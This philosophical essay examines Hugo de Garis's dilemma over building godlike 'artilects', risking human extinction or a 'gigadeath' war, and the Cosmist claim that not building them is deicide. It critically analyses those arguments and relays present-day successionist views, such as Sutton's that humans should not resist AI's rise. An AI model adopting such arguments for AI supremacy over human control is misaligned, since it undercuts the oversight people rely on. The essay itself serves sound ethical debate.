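# Hugo de Garis's dilemma of deicide or gigadeath

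## Artilects, Cosmists, Terrans and the dilemma

Hugo de Garis, a retired Australian computer scientist, has argued since 1989 that the central political dispute of the twenty-first century will be over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence, which he calls "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". If humanity builds artilects, he argues, it risks being exterminated by them. If it refuses, the people who want these gods to exist will regard preventing their existence as a crime. De Garis expects the two sides to fight a war over the question late in the century that kills billions.

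*The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published four years later, is the source of both accusations. Opponents of artilects see anyone willing to build them as a "speciecidal monster", ready to see the human species killed. Those who want artilects call these opponents "deicidal monsters", because they consider a decision not to build gods a kind of "deicide", or god-killing. De Garis treats the decision as strictly binary, so either choice brings one of the two charges. He sums up the dilemma in the slogan "Do we build gods, or do we build our potential exterminators?"

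### The camps

In the 2001 draft an artilect is a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain, a figure that de Garis derives from the physical limits of computer hardware. In a 1989 essay he had used the word more narrowly, for a machine clever enough to redesign itself by trial and error, and he added that such a machine is by definition beyond human control. Under that definition an obedient machine would not be an artilect, however intelligent it was, so nobody could answer the dilemma by proposing to build a safe artilect. The 2001 draft drops this condition and instead argues that people could never be certain how artilects would treat them.

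A Cosmist, from "cosmos", is someone who wants artilects built. De Garis infers that a Cosmist must also accept the risk of human extinction, since building artilects carries that risk. Cosmists think artilects are worth the risk, though they need not want humanity to die or even think it likely.

A Terran, from the Latin "terra" for earth, is someone who thinks artilects are too dangerous to build. The ban that de Garis has the Terrans demand applies only above a certain level of intelligence, so a Terran could accept a cleaning robot. But in his glossary, he also writes that Terrans will stop the Cosmists whatever the consequences, by a major war if necessary. That definition combines an opinion about machines with a willingness to kill for it. A person can hold the opinion without being willing to kill, and the war forecast depends in large part on how many Terrans would be willing.

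Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their own brains. In the draft, de Garis is unsure whether to classify early Cyborgs as a third category of people or a subgroup of the Cosmists. The two groups share a dream, but Cosmists would stay human and watch while Cyborgs became artilects themselves. De Garis thinks Terrans would see no important difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect.

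The glossary puts an asterisk beside every term that de Garis borrowed. "Cyborg" and "singularity" have one, but "Cosmist" does not. His Cosmism differs from Russian cosmism, an older current of thought going back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Nikolai Fedorov.

### Two ways for billions to die

De Garis uses "gigadeath" to mean deaths in the billions, the toll he expects from any major war late in this century. He estimates it by extending a graph of war deaths that starts with the Napoleonic wars. So the word originally referred to wars between humans. Because artilects might also kill billions of people, a reader who sees "deicide or gigadeath" as a pair of options will probably assume that gigadeath means killing by artilects.

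De Garis distinguishes an "artilect war" from a "species dominance war". An artilect war is between Cosmists and Terrans, all of them human, over whether to build artilects. A species dominance war is between a biological species and the artilects it has made. The terms are easy to confuse because he also calls the human argument about building artilects the "species dominance debate", and that debate leads to the artilect war. The species dominance war is the more general idea, since it could happen on any planet. He also imagines it recurring among machines, when artilects built from molecular parts face successors built from parts the size of subatomic particles.

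Terrans would have no chance in a war against artilects but might win one against other humans. They therefore have a reason to fight the artilect war early, as the only way to make sure that the species dominance war never comes. But whether they can do so depends on what de Garis calls "climbing time", the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the moment when that intelligence rises sharply. If the climb takes less than about five years, he says, the public argument will not have time to intensify and there will be no artilect war, though humans and artilects may still fight. He expected it to take at least ten years, probably a lot longer, and to begin no earlier than 2030.

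Artilects could exterminate humans without an ordinary war. De Garis compares it to a person swatting a mosquito. The machines might consider humans a pest or not care whether humans survived.

Once the two kinds of killing are separate, the possible courses of events look like this:

| What happens | Are artilects built? | Who kills whom |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity agrees to refuse | No | Nobody |
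| Humanity agrees to build | Yes | Perhaps artilects kill humans |
| The camps fight and the Terrans win | No | Humans kill billions of humans |
| The camps fight and the Cosmists win | Yes | Humans kill billions of humans, and artilects may kill the rest |

Gigadeath in de Garis's sense results from the disagreement over whether to build artilects rather than from either answer, and it happens whichever side wins. In the third row, humanity suffers gigadeath and also commits "deicide". De Garis recognizes how grim this is. He writes that humanity, to avoid the risk of being annihilated by machines, goes to war with itself and very nearly wipes itself out.

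### The brain builder

De Garis spent two decades building what he called artificial brains. Born in Sydney in 1947, he studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics, tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics and then worked in the computer industry, which bored him. At forty he went back to university. According to the Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, he received his doctorate in artificial intelligence from Brussels in 1991.

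De Garis evolved circuits rather than designing them. For his doctorate he connected each of 16 simulated neurons to all 16, itself included, for a total of 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as an eight-digit binary number, so a string of 2,048 ones and zeros described the whole network. He started with about a hundred random strings and had each network move a pair of simulated stick legs. He kept the strings whose legs walked farthest, copied them, flipped a few digits at random, swapped segments between pairs of strings and tested the results. After hundreds of rounds the legs walked quite well.

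In 1992 an engineer told de Garis about chips that a string of binary digits can rewire, and de Garis realised that he could run the same process directly in electronics, far faster than in software. He helped found the research field of evolvable hardware on that idea. In 1993, at ATR, a telecommunications laboratory near Kyoto, he set out to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. The engineer Michael Korkin built the machine for it in Colorado. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the machine was as fast as 10,000 ordinary desktop computers of the time for this one task. Its main limitation, according to Goertzel, was that the user had to specify exactly what output the network should give for each input, and some kinds of learning, such as learning to deal with other minds, don't fit that form.

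The brain was meant to control a robot kitten. *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (Bashor, 1999) reported a plan to use 40 million neurons in up to 32,000 modules and have the kitten walking within a couple of years. In the 2001 draft, de Garis wrote that his current work involved nearly 100 million neurons, about a tenth of the original goal. By then he had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt that year, and then to Utah State University. In 2006 he left Utah for China, where he directed a four-year, three-million-yuan project at Xiamen University to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules, and he retired in 2010.

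None of these machines was close to thinking, as de Garis acknowledged. He told Goertzel that real AI was still many decades away because nobody knew what an idea was in the brain or how memory was stored. His own results therefore give little support to his forecast of artilects, which rests instead on the steady shrinking of computer components and on future neuroscience that would explain how to use them.

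Goertzel was struck that de Garis kept building artificial brains while warning that such work might destroy the world. De Garis answered that being part of the problem obliged him to raise the alarm. He also thought it was too early to stop, since the robots of the next few decades would be useful and the dangerous ones were a long way off.

### How the argument grew

De Garis made the accusation at the centre of the dilemma before he used the word "deicide" for it. In the 1989 essay, published in a philosophy journal in 1990, he compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about what splitting the atom might lead to. He then imagined that the world had managed to ban artilects, and asked whether the ban should last for ever. He wondered whether humanity might have a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution, which would make holding back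 a "crime" on a cosmic scale, but he left this as a question and gave no argument for the duty. The essay describes a bitter military conflict between the two camps, which it calls "Cosmists" and "Terras", but it doesn't include gigadeath. It mentions billions of deaths only in the comparison with nuclear physicists, as the result of a nuclear war.

De Garis also suggested in the essay that humanity might escape the dilemma by shipping the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences alone. He granted that some Terran politicians would worry about the artilects coming back.

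By 1997 de Garis expected that exit to lead to war. His argument was then circulating among the extropians, an internet community of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits. In January Eugene Leitl forwarded to their mailing list a text in which de Garis wrote that failing to develop a vastly superior species would be a "cosmic error". In August Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised for the same list an interview that de Garis had given to *Wired* magazine. Finney compared him with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected intelligent machines to leave for space but thought they would let the earth alone for some time while their skills matured. De Garis expected the Terrans to come after the Cosmists and try to destroy them, and the Cosmists to arm themselves as fast as they could. Finney was not much alarmed, since de Garis was then working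 on a brain of a million neurons and sounded to him as though he had "a ways to go".

Around the turn of 2000, de Garis raised the question with British academics in *Times Higher Education*, predicting that it would dominate the politics of the coming century. The 2001 draft sets out the full argument, with a chapter each for the Cosmist and Terran cases, the matched charges of speciecide and deicide, and the forecast of gigadeath. Its tone is darker than in 1989. De Garis says that he lies awake looking for a realistic way to avoid the war and has not found one. He sides with the Cosmists, with evident discomfort, but is also partly Terran.

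The printed book came out in 2005 with the subtitle *Cosmists vs. Terrans: A Bitter Controversy Concerning Whether Humanity Should Build Godlike Massively Intelligent Machines*. It brought the argument to a wider public, and de Garis has been identified with it ever since. In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, for example, Danaylov (2012) introduced him to listeners as the author of a "doomsday book".

For a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, de Garis wrote a short paper, also called *The Artilect War*, which reduces the case to numbered points. The largest change is that the Cyborgs now appear as a third camp with their own section of arguments, though de Garis still hedges with "two (arguably three)" groups. He also explains why the Terrans would have to strike first, before the machines became too strong to fight. He ends by asking philosophers, who in his view were largely unaware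 of the issue, to found a branch of applied ethics called "artilect ethics", which would consider, among other things, what rights artilects should have relative to humans. He had asked for something similar in 1989, but his concern then was what artilects might do to people, and he did not discuss the machines' rights.

De Garis still asks the same question. In June 2026, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarised his interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In the interview, de Garis was impressed enough by current AI systems to treat them almost as intellectual companions. He doubted that humanity could guarantee lasting control over machines that improve themselves.

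## The Cosmist charge that not building a god is like killing one

In the 2001 draft, de Garis admits that the Cosmists' arguments must be overwhelmingly powerful to outweigh the horror of risking the human species. He then gives six, starting with the one he finds strongest. Four are meant as reasons for wanting artilects to exist: the "big picture", a religion that scientists could accept, the attraction of building gods, and the human urge to strive. The other two, on economic and military momentum, are forecasts that people will build artilects whatever anyone argues.

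### Reasons and forecasts

The "big picture" argument is about scale. The sun is one of some 200 billion stars in one galaxy among billions, and a human life lasts about three-quarters of a century, while the universe is billions of years old. De Garis says that human beings are insignificant and that their extinction would make no difference on that scale. An artilect could belong to the big picture as people cannot, because it need never die, could leave the earth easily, and would have billions of years to work out how the universe functions.

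The size of the universe supports this argument less than de Garis supposes. If the death of humanity doesn't matter on a cosmic scale, neither does whether anyone builds an artilect, so the scale of the universe can't favour either side. The argument then rests on the idea that a long, powerful and well-informed existence is worth more than a short and ignorant one. Many people would partly agree, but this is a claim about value, and astronomy does not establish it.

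The religious argument is more personal. De Garis regards traditional religions as superstition, but he shares the impulse behind them and felt it more strongly in his fifties, as his friends began to die. An artilect is a god he can believe in, because it breaks no law of physics and people could build it. He also compares it to a pyramid, a mark that its builders leave behind. This explains why a Cosmist would use a word like "deicide". The argument shows that artilects would satisfy a need that some humans have, but not that other people must help to satisfy it, least of all at the risk of their lives.

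De Garis then tries to convey how godlike an artilect could be. He imagines one the size of an asteroid, with $10^{40}$ atoms that each store one bit and can switch in a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds). That gives $10^{55}$ operations a second. A human brain has about $10^{15}$ connections, each handling about 10 bits a second, which gives $10^{16}$ operations a second, or roughly $10^{25}$ over a life of eighty years. The artilect could therefore do the processing of $10^{30}$ human lifetimes every second. It could also rearrange its own matter, run evolutionary experiments on parts of itself and keep whatever worked. De Garis also says that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion people, but the arithmetic covers only computing capacity and doesn't establish that claim.

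De Garis considers becoming an artilect himself. He would begin with 10% more intelligence, to appreciate string theory with less effort, then add another 10%, and he sees no reason to stop there. But his original human mind would be a negligible part of a mind as large as an asteroid. He concludes that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and treat it as his child. The comparison is useful because philosophers have long asked whether parents can wrong a child by not conceiving it.

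The argument from striving is that people can't help pushing at limits. Early humans walked out of Africa, Hillary climbed Everest and astronauts reached the moon. De Garis thinks evolution favoured curiosity because curious apes learned faster about their surroundings. He also expects the whole world to become rich this century and then bored, and he can think of no better cure than building artilects.

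Much of this is also a forecast. The claim that our genes will drive us to build artilects is about what we will do, and doesn't show that we should. De Garis says that evolution also gave us a fear of the unfamiliar, which he counts on the Terran side. If that fear is as natural as curiosity, then curiosity can't settle the matter just by being natural. The remaining reason is that great projects make human lives better, but that benefit goes to humans and stops if the project kills them.

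Neither of the two arguments from momentum is meant to show that artilects would be good. De Garis expects enormous industries in conversational computers, household robots and teaching machines, run by people who would lose money and power if the research stopped. He also expects the United States and China to keep building smarter weapons because neither can trust the other to stop. He calls these arguments "passive" because they have their effect whether or not any Cosmist makes them. Both forecasts could come true even if artilects were a terrible idea. De Garis concedes the principle at the end of his chapter on technology, writing that "can does not imply ought". The usefulness of the early products doesn't help the Cosmists much, because the Terran ban would not cover them. And if nobody could stop artilects from arriving, nobody could commit deicide by refusing to build them.

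### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis tells a story to explain why he is a Cosmist at heart. An extraterrestrial with godlike technology visits the earth three billion years ago, finds only single-celled bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. There will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asks whether this is a tragedy, and notes that the rise of larger creatures was bad for the bacteria, since those creatures ate them in vast numbers. He then asks what artilects might create as their equivalent of the Ninth if they came into existence and billions of people died as a result. He answers that we are too dumb to know, just as a mouse is too dumb to study general relativity.

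He leaves the argument for the reader to draw out. It seems to go like this:

1. It would have been a tragedy if the visitor had stopped evolution at the bacterial stage.
2. That is so even though complex life was bad for a great many bacteria.
3. Humans stand to artilects as bacteria stand to humans.
4. So it would be a tragedy to stop at the human stage, even if artilects were bad for a great many humans.

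This argument shows at most that never building artilects would be a tragedy. To call it a crime, de Garis needs a guilty party, and the visitor looks guilty because it sabotages a process already under way. Complex life would have evolved if the visitor had left the bacteria alone, whereas artilects will not exist unless somebody builds them. A Terran who declines to build them is more like a visitor who finds a lifeless planet, could seed it with bacteria, and flies on. The universe may be poorer for that, but it would be odd to call this visitor a killer, and most people would not think it had done anything wrong.

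A Cosmist could reply that people have already started building artilects, in laboratories like de Garis's own, and that a global ban would be an intervention much like the visitor's. This is partly right, since a ban stops people from doing what they would otherwise have done, and Terrans who killed to enforce it would bear a heavy responsibility. But they would bear it toward the Cosmists, whose work and perhaps lives they had taken, and the reply doesn't show that they would also have wronged an artilect.

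The visitor's change is also permanent, because de Garis stipulates that the bacteria can never recover. A later generation could repeal a ban on artilects, but human extinction would be permanent too. The bacteria story bears mainly on whether a ban should be permanent, a question de Garis had raised in 1989. It gives little reason to object to a pause of a century or two, which is very short compared with three billion years.

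The story is persuasive partly because bacteria have so little to lose. As far as anyone knows, they have no feelings, plans or attachments, so hardly anyone minds that larger creatures ate them. If the visitor had instead found a planet of people with languages and families, and had decided against replacing them with something cleverer, far fewer listeners would call that a tragedy. De Garis may be right that an artilect would be as far above us as we are above bacteria, but its existence would not make our lives any less rich or give us any less to lose. The bacteria also survived, and they still live almost everywhere on earth, including inside us. The story therefore describes a new kind of life arriving while the old kind carried on, whereas the Terrans fear that humans would not survive.

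Listeners can also hear the Ninth Symphony and judge that it was worth having, and this evidence makes the bacterial case convincing. De Garis says that we could not recognise the artilects' equivalent. If he is right, we lack such evidence and cannot know that what artilects create would be worth the sacrifice.

The story does make it plausible that a world can be worse for lacking something, even if that thing never existed. Whether that amounts to deicide depends on what a Cosmist means by the word. It could mean killing a being that exists, wronging a possible being by never creating it, or leaving the universe with less value than it might have had.

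### Killing an artilect that exists

Killing requires a victim, and a finished artilect could be one. In the 2001 draft, de Garis prints a letter from a critic who proposes putting an artilect in front of a mirror and destroying it if it recognises itself. De Garis replies that many Cosmists would consider this murder. They would have a good case if the artilect had moral status, meaning that its interests counted for their own sake. "Deicide" would then be a fair word for destroying a machine of godlike intelligence. But if Terrans ban artilects before any are built, there is no artilect to kill.

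Some cases fall between not building an artilect and killing one. In the scenario that de Garis finds most plausible, the Cosmists secretly start building artilects in an asteroid colony and the Terrans find out. He expects artilects to assemble and grow themselves somewhat as embryos do, so an attack might destroy one that was half grown. Whether that would count as killing someone would depend on what the half-grown artilect could already feel or want, and people who disagree about human embryos would probably disagree about this too. De Garis, however, uses "deicide" for the decision not to build artilects at all.

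Building artilects might lead to more god-killing than refusing to build them. In the 1989 essay, de Garis raised a problem with artilects improving themselves by trial and error. The altered versions might be autonomous and potentially immortal, and they might refuse to die when their "parents" judged the experiment a failure. If the parents terminated them anyway, that would be literal deicide. If not, every experiment would add another immortal being that needed resources. He suggested that artilects might limit their experiments, accept replacement by newer versions or migrate into space. A Cosmist who thinks killing a god is a monstrous crime ought to find this at least as worrying as a Terran ban.

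The two accusations that de Garis pairs are therefore unequal, because the Cosmists' charge of deicide involves a victim who is never alive. The Terrans' charge of speciecide involves the deaths of real people, though the Cosmists risk these deaths and do not intend them.

De Garis hedges the word "deicide" and leaves the accusation to the Cosmists. In his own voice he usually says "tragedy", which does not imply a killing. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), for example, he called the extinction of humanity a lesser tragedy than never seeing artilects born, and admitted that this was monstrous in human terms.

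### Wronging an artilect that never exists

A Cosmist might answer that we can wrong an artilect that never exists, because the wrong is keeping it from existing. If an artilect is something like a child, this is the claim that parents can wrong a child by not having it.

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that utilitarians need not think couples ought to have children whenever the children would be happy. Wanting as much happiness as possible seems to imply such a duty, but Narveson held that our duties concern how our actions affect people, and that a couple who have no child have not deprived anybody of happiness. If they knowingly have a child who will be miserable, however, that child has a complaint.

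The American philosopher Jeff McMahan named this pair of judgements "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), and philosophers now usually call it the procreation asymmetry. As McMahan stated it, we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than no life at all, but no reason, or only a fairly weak one, to create a life because it would be worth living.

On this view, leaving an artilect unbuilt doesn't wrong it, however good its existence would have been. Greater intelligence or a longer life makes no difference, because a being that never exists misses neither eighty years of bliss nor a billion.

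The asymmetry is easy to believe but hard to explain. If a happy child loses nothing by never existing, then a miserable child presumably gains nothing by never existing, so it is unclear who benefits when we don't create one. In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), Johann Frick offered an explanation based on an analogy with promises. People ought to keep the promises they make, but they have no reason to make promises just so that they can keep them. Frick argued that our reasons to make lives go well have the same form, in that we should make sure someone's life goes well if we create them. On this view, we violate that standard by creating a miserable person but not by creating nobody.

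On Frick's account, anyone who built an artilect would have to make sure that its existence was worth having, but people who refused to build one would have no obligation. This is awkward for de Garis, who writes at length about what artilects could do but very little about whether they would enjoy it. If the asymmetry is right, a chance that artilects would suffer is a strong reason not to build them, while a chance that they would be blissful is little or no reason to build them.

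Some philosophers reject the asymmetry. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. If so, building an artilect might benefit it, perhaps enormously. But the Cosmist still can't point to a victim if nobody builds it, because no artilect would exist to go without the benefit, as an existing person does when others withhold one. One can hold that it would be good to create happy beings and still deny that the uncreated ones have a grievance.

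If an unbuilt artilect did have a grievance, there would be far too many grievances, because every possible artilect that was never built would have one. The $10^{40}$ bits of an asteroid-sized artilect can be arranged in $2^{10^{40}}$ ways. Nearly all of these arrangements would be junk, but those that amounted to a working mind would presumably still be too many to count. Cosmists who turned an asteroid into one such mind would have passed over all the others. If passing over an artilect is killing it, they would be guilty of only one fewer killing than the Terrans, who would build none.

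If not building an artilect is like killing one, building more of them would hardly reduce the number of victims. The Cosmists would also have to answer for every delay, including the one de Garis wanted, in which brain-based computers would clean houses for some decades before humanity decided whether to go further. By the same reasoning, a couple with three children would have wronged every other child they might have conceived.

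A Cosmist will probably say that what matters is building the first one, and de Garis does write of denying the creation of the "first true artilect". But with real killing, sparing one victim doesn't excuse the deaths of the others. If building a single artilect is enough to clear the Cosmists of the charge, then their complaint is that a universe with no artilects is worse than a universe with some, and it was never on behalf of the particular artilects that are not built.

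### Leaving the universe with less value

Philosophers call such a reason "impersonal", because it doesn't depend on an outcome being better or worse for anyone in particular. Parfit gave a famous argument that such reasons exist. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child now and will give it a bad start in life. If she waited several years, she would have a different child and could give that one a better start. The child she has now can hardly complain, since its life is worth living and it would not have existed if she had waited. Yet most people think she had a reason to wait. If they are right, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody.

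The principle Parfit drew from this case covers only choices in which the same number of people will exist either way. Creating artilects would change how many beings exist, so the Cosmist needs a stronger principle, such as the totalist one. Totalists hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and that adding a new happy life increases the sum just as making an existing life happier does. If an artilect would have an immense amount of well-being, a totalist has to count its absence as an immense loss.

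A strict totalist might even agree that refusing to build a god is like killing one. On this view, killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses the good life they would have had, and because it causes fear and grief. That good life is also missing if nobody creates the being who would have lived it. This is the closest the charge of deicide comes to being literally true. But the same person must also hold that declining to conceive a happy child is as bad as painlessly killing one, apart from the effects on everyone else, and most people would sooner give up totalism than accept that.

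Parfit identified another unwelcome consequence of totalism. If only the sum of well-being matters, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of very happy people. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and hoped to find a theory that avoided it. Some totalists accept it, replying that our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable and that rival theories have consequences just as hard to believe. These replies are reasonable, and a Cosmist who relies on them takes a position that serious philosophers defend.

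But totalism doesn't imply that anyone should hurry to build artilects. The sum includes human beings and all their descendants, so a totalist must subtract what the world would lose if artilects killed them, and allow for the possibility that artilects would feel nothing. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do. So the Terrans can give an impersonal reason for their position as easily as the Cosmists can.

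In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a vast number of potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays in settling the universe. But he concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed, since cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A totalist who accepts this could support a very long moratorium on artilects if it made the eventual result safer, but would object to a permanent ban.

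De Garis often seems less interested in total well-being than in whether evolution gets beyond what he calls the "puny human level". Someone could hold that a universe with no higher minds lacks something that no number of happy humans could make up for. But de Garis thinks it almost certain that the universe already has higher minds. He explains our failure to find extraterrestrials by supposing that countless civilisations have built artilects, which take no more interest in us than we take in moss. If he is right, gods exist whatever the Terrans decide. One planet's refusal to build them might still reduce total well-being, but it would hold evolution at the human level only on earth.

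### Present-day versions

People with views close to Cosmism are now called "AI successionists". In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes a definition from the news site Vox, which says that successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it "actually wrong to try to keep the machines down", and would hand the world over even if that meant human extinction. Keeping the machines down could mean subjugating ones that exist or never building them, and only the second resembles what de Garis calls deicide.

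Torres dislikes the label for a different reason. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to take over, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. In de Garis's terms, these people are closer to Cyborgs than to Cosmists.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, is probably the most eminent person to welcome succession. He argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is inevitable. He said that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will end up with the most resources and power. Like de Garis's arguments from momentum, this is a prediction, and it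 doesn't show that the outcome would be good. Sutton allows that it could turn out well or badly.

Sutton gives his reasons for welcoming it separately, and they resemble the big picture. He told Patel that from "the point of view of the universe", the arrival of designed minds is one of four great stages, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and that people should be proud of bringing it about. In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) again called AI the next big step in the universe's development and recommended meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

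Sutton did not accuse anyone of a crime. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them. He warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always get their way because they came first. But he also wanted change to be voluntary, not imposed, which is hard to reconcile with a Cosmist who would risk everyone's life on artilects that billions of people had not agreed to.

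According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, and that humans should not resist the rise of AI. If such systems have moral status, mistreating one that exists would wrong it, but it doesn't follow that anybody wrongs them by not building them.

Others only expect the handover, or approve of it without mentioning a duty. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who was resigned to humans living under a benevolent AI, though he said it was not the outcome he preferred. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk said that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and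 then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to be endorsing the replacement of humanity. Even on that reading, he was describing what would count as success, and failing to create a superintelligence does not kill one.

Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who said that he meets many people in AI who think "it would be good to wipe out people". This is a more extreme view than de Garis's. He accepts a risk of extinction but is horrified by the prospect. By Lanier's account, these people think extinction would be good, but he did not report any of them saying that unbuilt machines are victims.

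Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises symposiums on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", comes closest to saying that it is wrong to refuse to build a godlike AI. In a *Wired* report, partly reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a critic who once held similar views, attributes to him the belief that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Refusing for ever would violate such a duty.

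Faggella knows this is a minority view. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, when the former congressman Brad Carson told one of the symposiums that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

According to Shapiro, the duty serves what Faggella calls "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean roughly the spark of life. The duty is therefore an impersonal reason, like the totalist's, and isn't owed to any particular machine that doesn't yet exist. It also requires the successor to be worthy. De Garis thinks nobody could be certain beforehand how an artilect would behave, so a person who accepted Faggella's duty could still refuse to build one until there was some way to tell.

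## Whether one artilect could be worth more than trillions of people

The Cosmists can argue that a universe with no artilects would lack something of enormous value, even if their absence harms no one. If artilects might kill everyone, the size of that value matters a great deal. De Garis's Cosmists measure that value in human lives, and they set it so high that almost any risk looks worth taking.

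In the 2001 draft, de Garis attributes this valuation to other people. In the first chapter, the Cosmists think that one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, and towards the end of the book only "the diehard Cosmists" think so. In the chapter on the war, he imagines fanatical leaders who would trade a billion lives for a single artilect, because to them it equals trillions of trillions of trillions of people. But in his essay of the same year, he writes in his own voice that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion humans. He doesn't explain the quotation marks around "worth", and elsewhere he refuses to make the fanatics' trade.

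### Where the number comes from

De Garis set out the arithmetic most clearly in his 2008 paper. He again puts the brain at $10^{16}$ bit operations a second, this time counting $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^4$ connections each. A hand-held object contains roughly a trillion trillion atoms, so at one bit per atom and one flip per femtosecond it performs about $10^{39}$ operations a second, which de Garis rounds up to $10^{40}$. He gives an asteroid-sized artilect $10^{52}$. Dividing by the figure for the brain gives

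$$\frac{10^{40}}{10^{16}} = 10^{24} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{52}}{10^{16}} = 10^{36}$$

The first ratio is a trillion trillion and the second is a trillion trillion trillion. De Garis uses the same two numbers for how many human lives an artilect is worth. He offers no separate argument for this, so he seems to have treated a ratio of computing speeds as a ratio of worth. The asteroid in the 2001 draft was a thousand times faster still, doing $10^{30}$ human lifetimes of processing a second.

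In the draft, de Garis also compares artilects with brains by estimating how many brains they could simulate. He allows a trillion bits per neuron, which he admits may be overkill, and $10^{10}$ neurons per brain. An asteroid with $10^{40}$ atoms could then hold $10^{18}$ simulated brains, but a hand-held artilect with $10^{24}$ atoms could hold only a hundred. He expects electronic brains to think a million times faster than ours, so these hundred would do as much thinking as a hundred million people. That is only about 1% of the people now alive, whereas the comparison of bit rates equated the same machine with a trillion trillion people. The results differ by a factor of $10^{16}$ because the bit-rate method counts flipping atoms rather than the working brains those atoms could simulate.

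### From processing to intelligence

A Cosmist who infers an artilect's moral worth from its operations per second has to assume that its processing would produce intelligence, and that its intelligence would produce something that could matter, such as happiness or great achievements. The Cosmist must also assume that moral worth is strictly proportional to how much of that good there is, so that an artilect with $10^{24}$ times as much of it as one person is worth as much as $10^{24}$ people.

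De Garis knows that the first step is not automatic. In the 2001 essay, de Garis calls speed and size prerequisites for massive intelligence but not guarantees of it. In the 2008 paper, de Garis notes that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's $10^{16}$ operations a second but were nowhere near intelligent by human standards. If operations measured worth, each of those computers would have been worth about one person. The fastest supercomputers now exceed $10^{18}$ operations a second, so by that measure firefighters at a burning data centre ought to save one of them before a hundred people.

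The measure gives odd results for animals too. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014) that an African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. If each neuron has the ten thousand connections that de Garis assumes, an elephant is worth three people by this measure.

More computing often improves performance, but not in proportion. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could examine perhaps three. Deep Blue won the match by only 3½ points to 2½.

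It is also unclear what "a trillion trillion times smarter" means. De Garis suggests plotting people's IQs against features of their brains and extending the line. But an IQ score measures how a person ranks among others who take the test. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, and the scale cannot be used to describe a being as $10^{24}$ times smarter than people.

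De Garis comes closer to a real unit of achievement when he estimates how fast an artilect could learn. He supposes that human knowledge doubles every ten years, during which ten billion brains perform about $10^{35}$ operations. An asteroid-sized artilect performing $10^{55}$ operations a second could therefore produce $10^{20}$ times all human knowledge every second. This assumes that producing knowledge requires only computation. Most of what ten billion brains do in a decade is unrelated to research, and research often has to wait for physical events. A drug trial takes years because patients take years to recover or die. De Garis also calculates that an artilect of merely human intelligence could finish a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds. That might be possible in pure mathematics, but a thesis on how elephants raise their young would require observing them for much longer.

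An artilect could still be far more intelligent than any human, but the ratio of $10^{24}$ is not an estimate of how much more. A Cosmist could better defend the claim about worth by starting with what an artilect's life might contain instead of with bit rates.

### More well-being

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more happiness from whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness would have to sacrifice everything to it, including all other people. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but a Cosmist can accept the conclusion and propose building such a creature.

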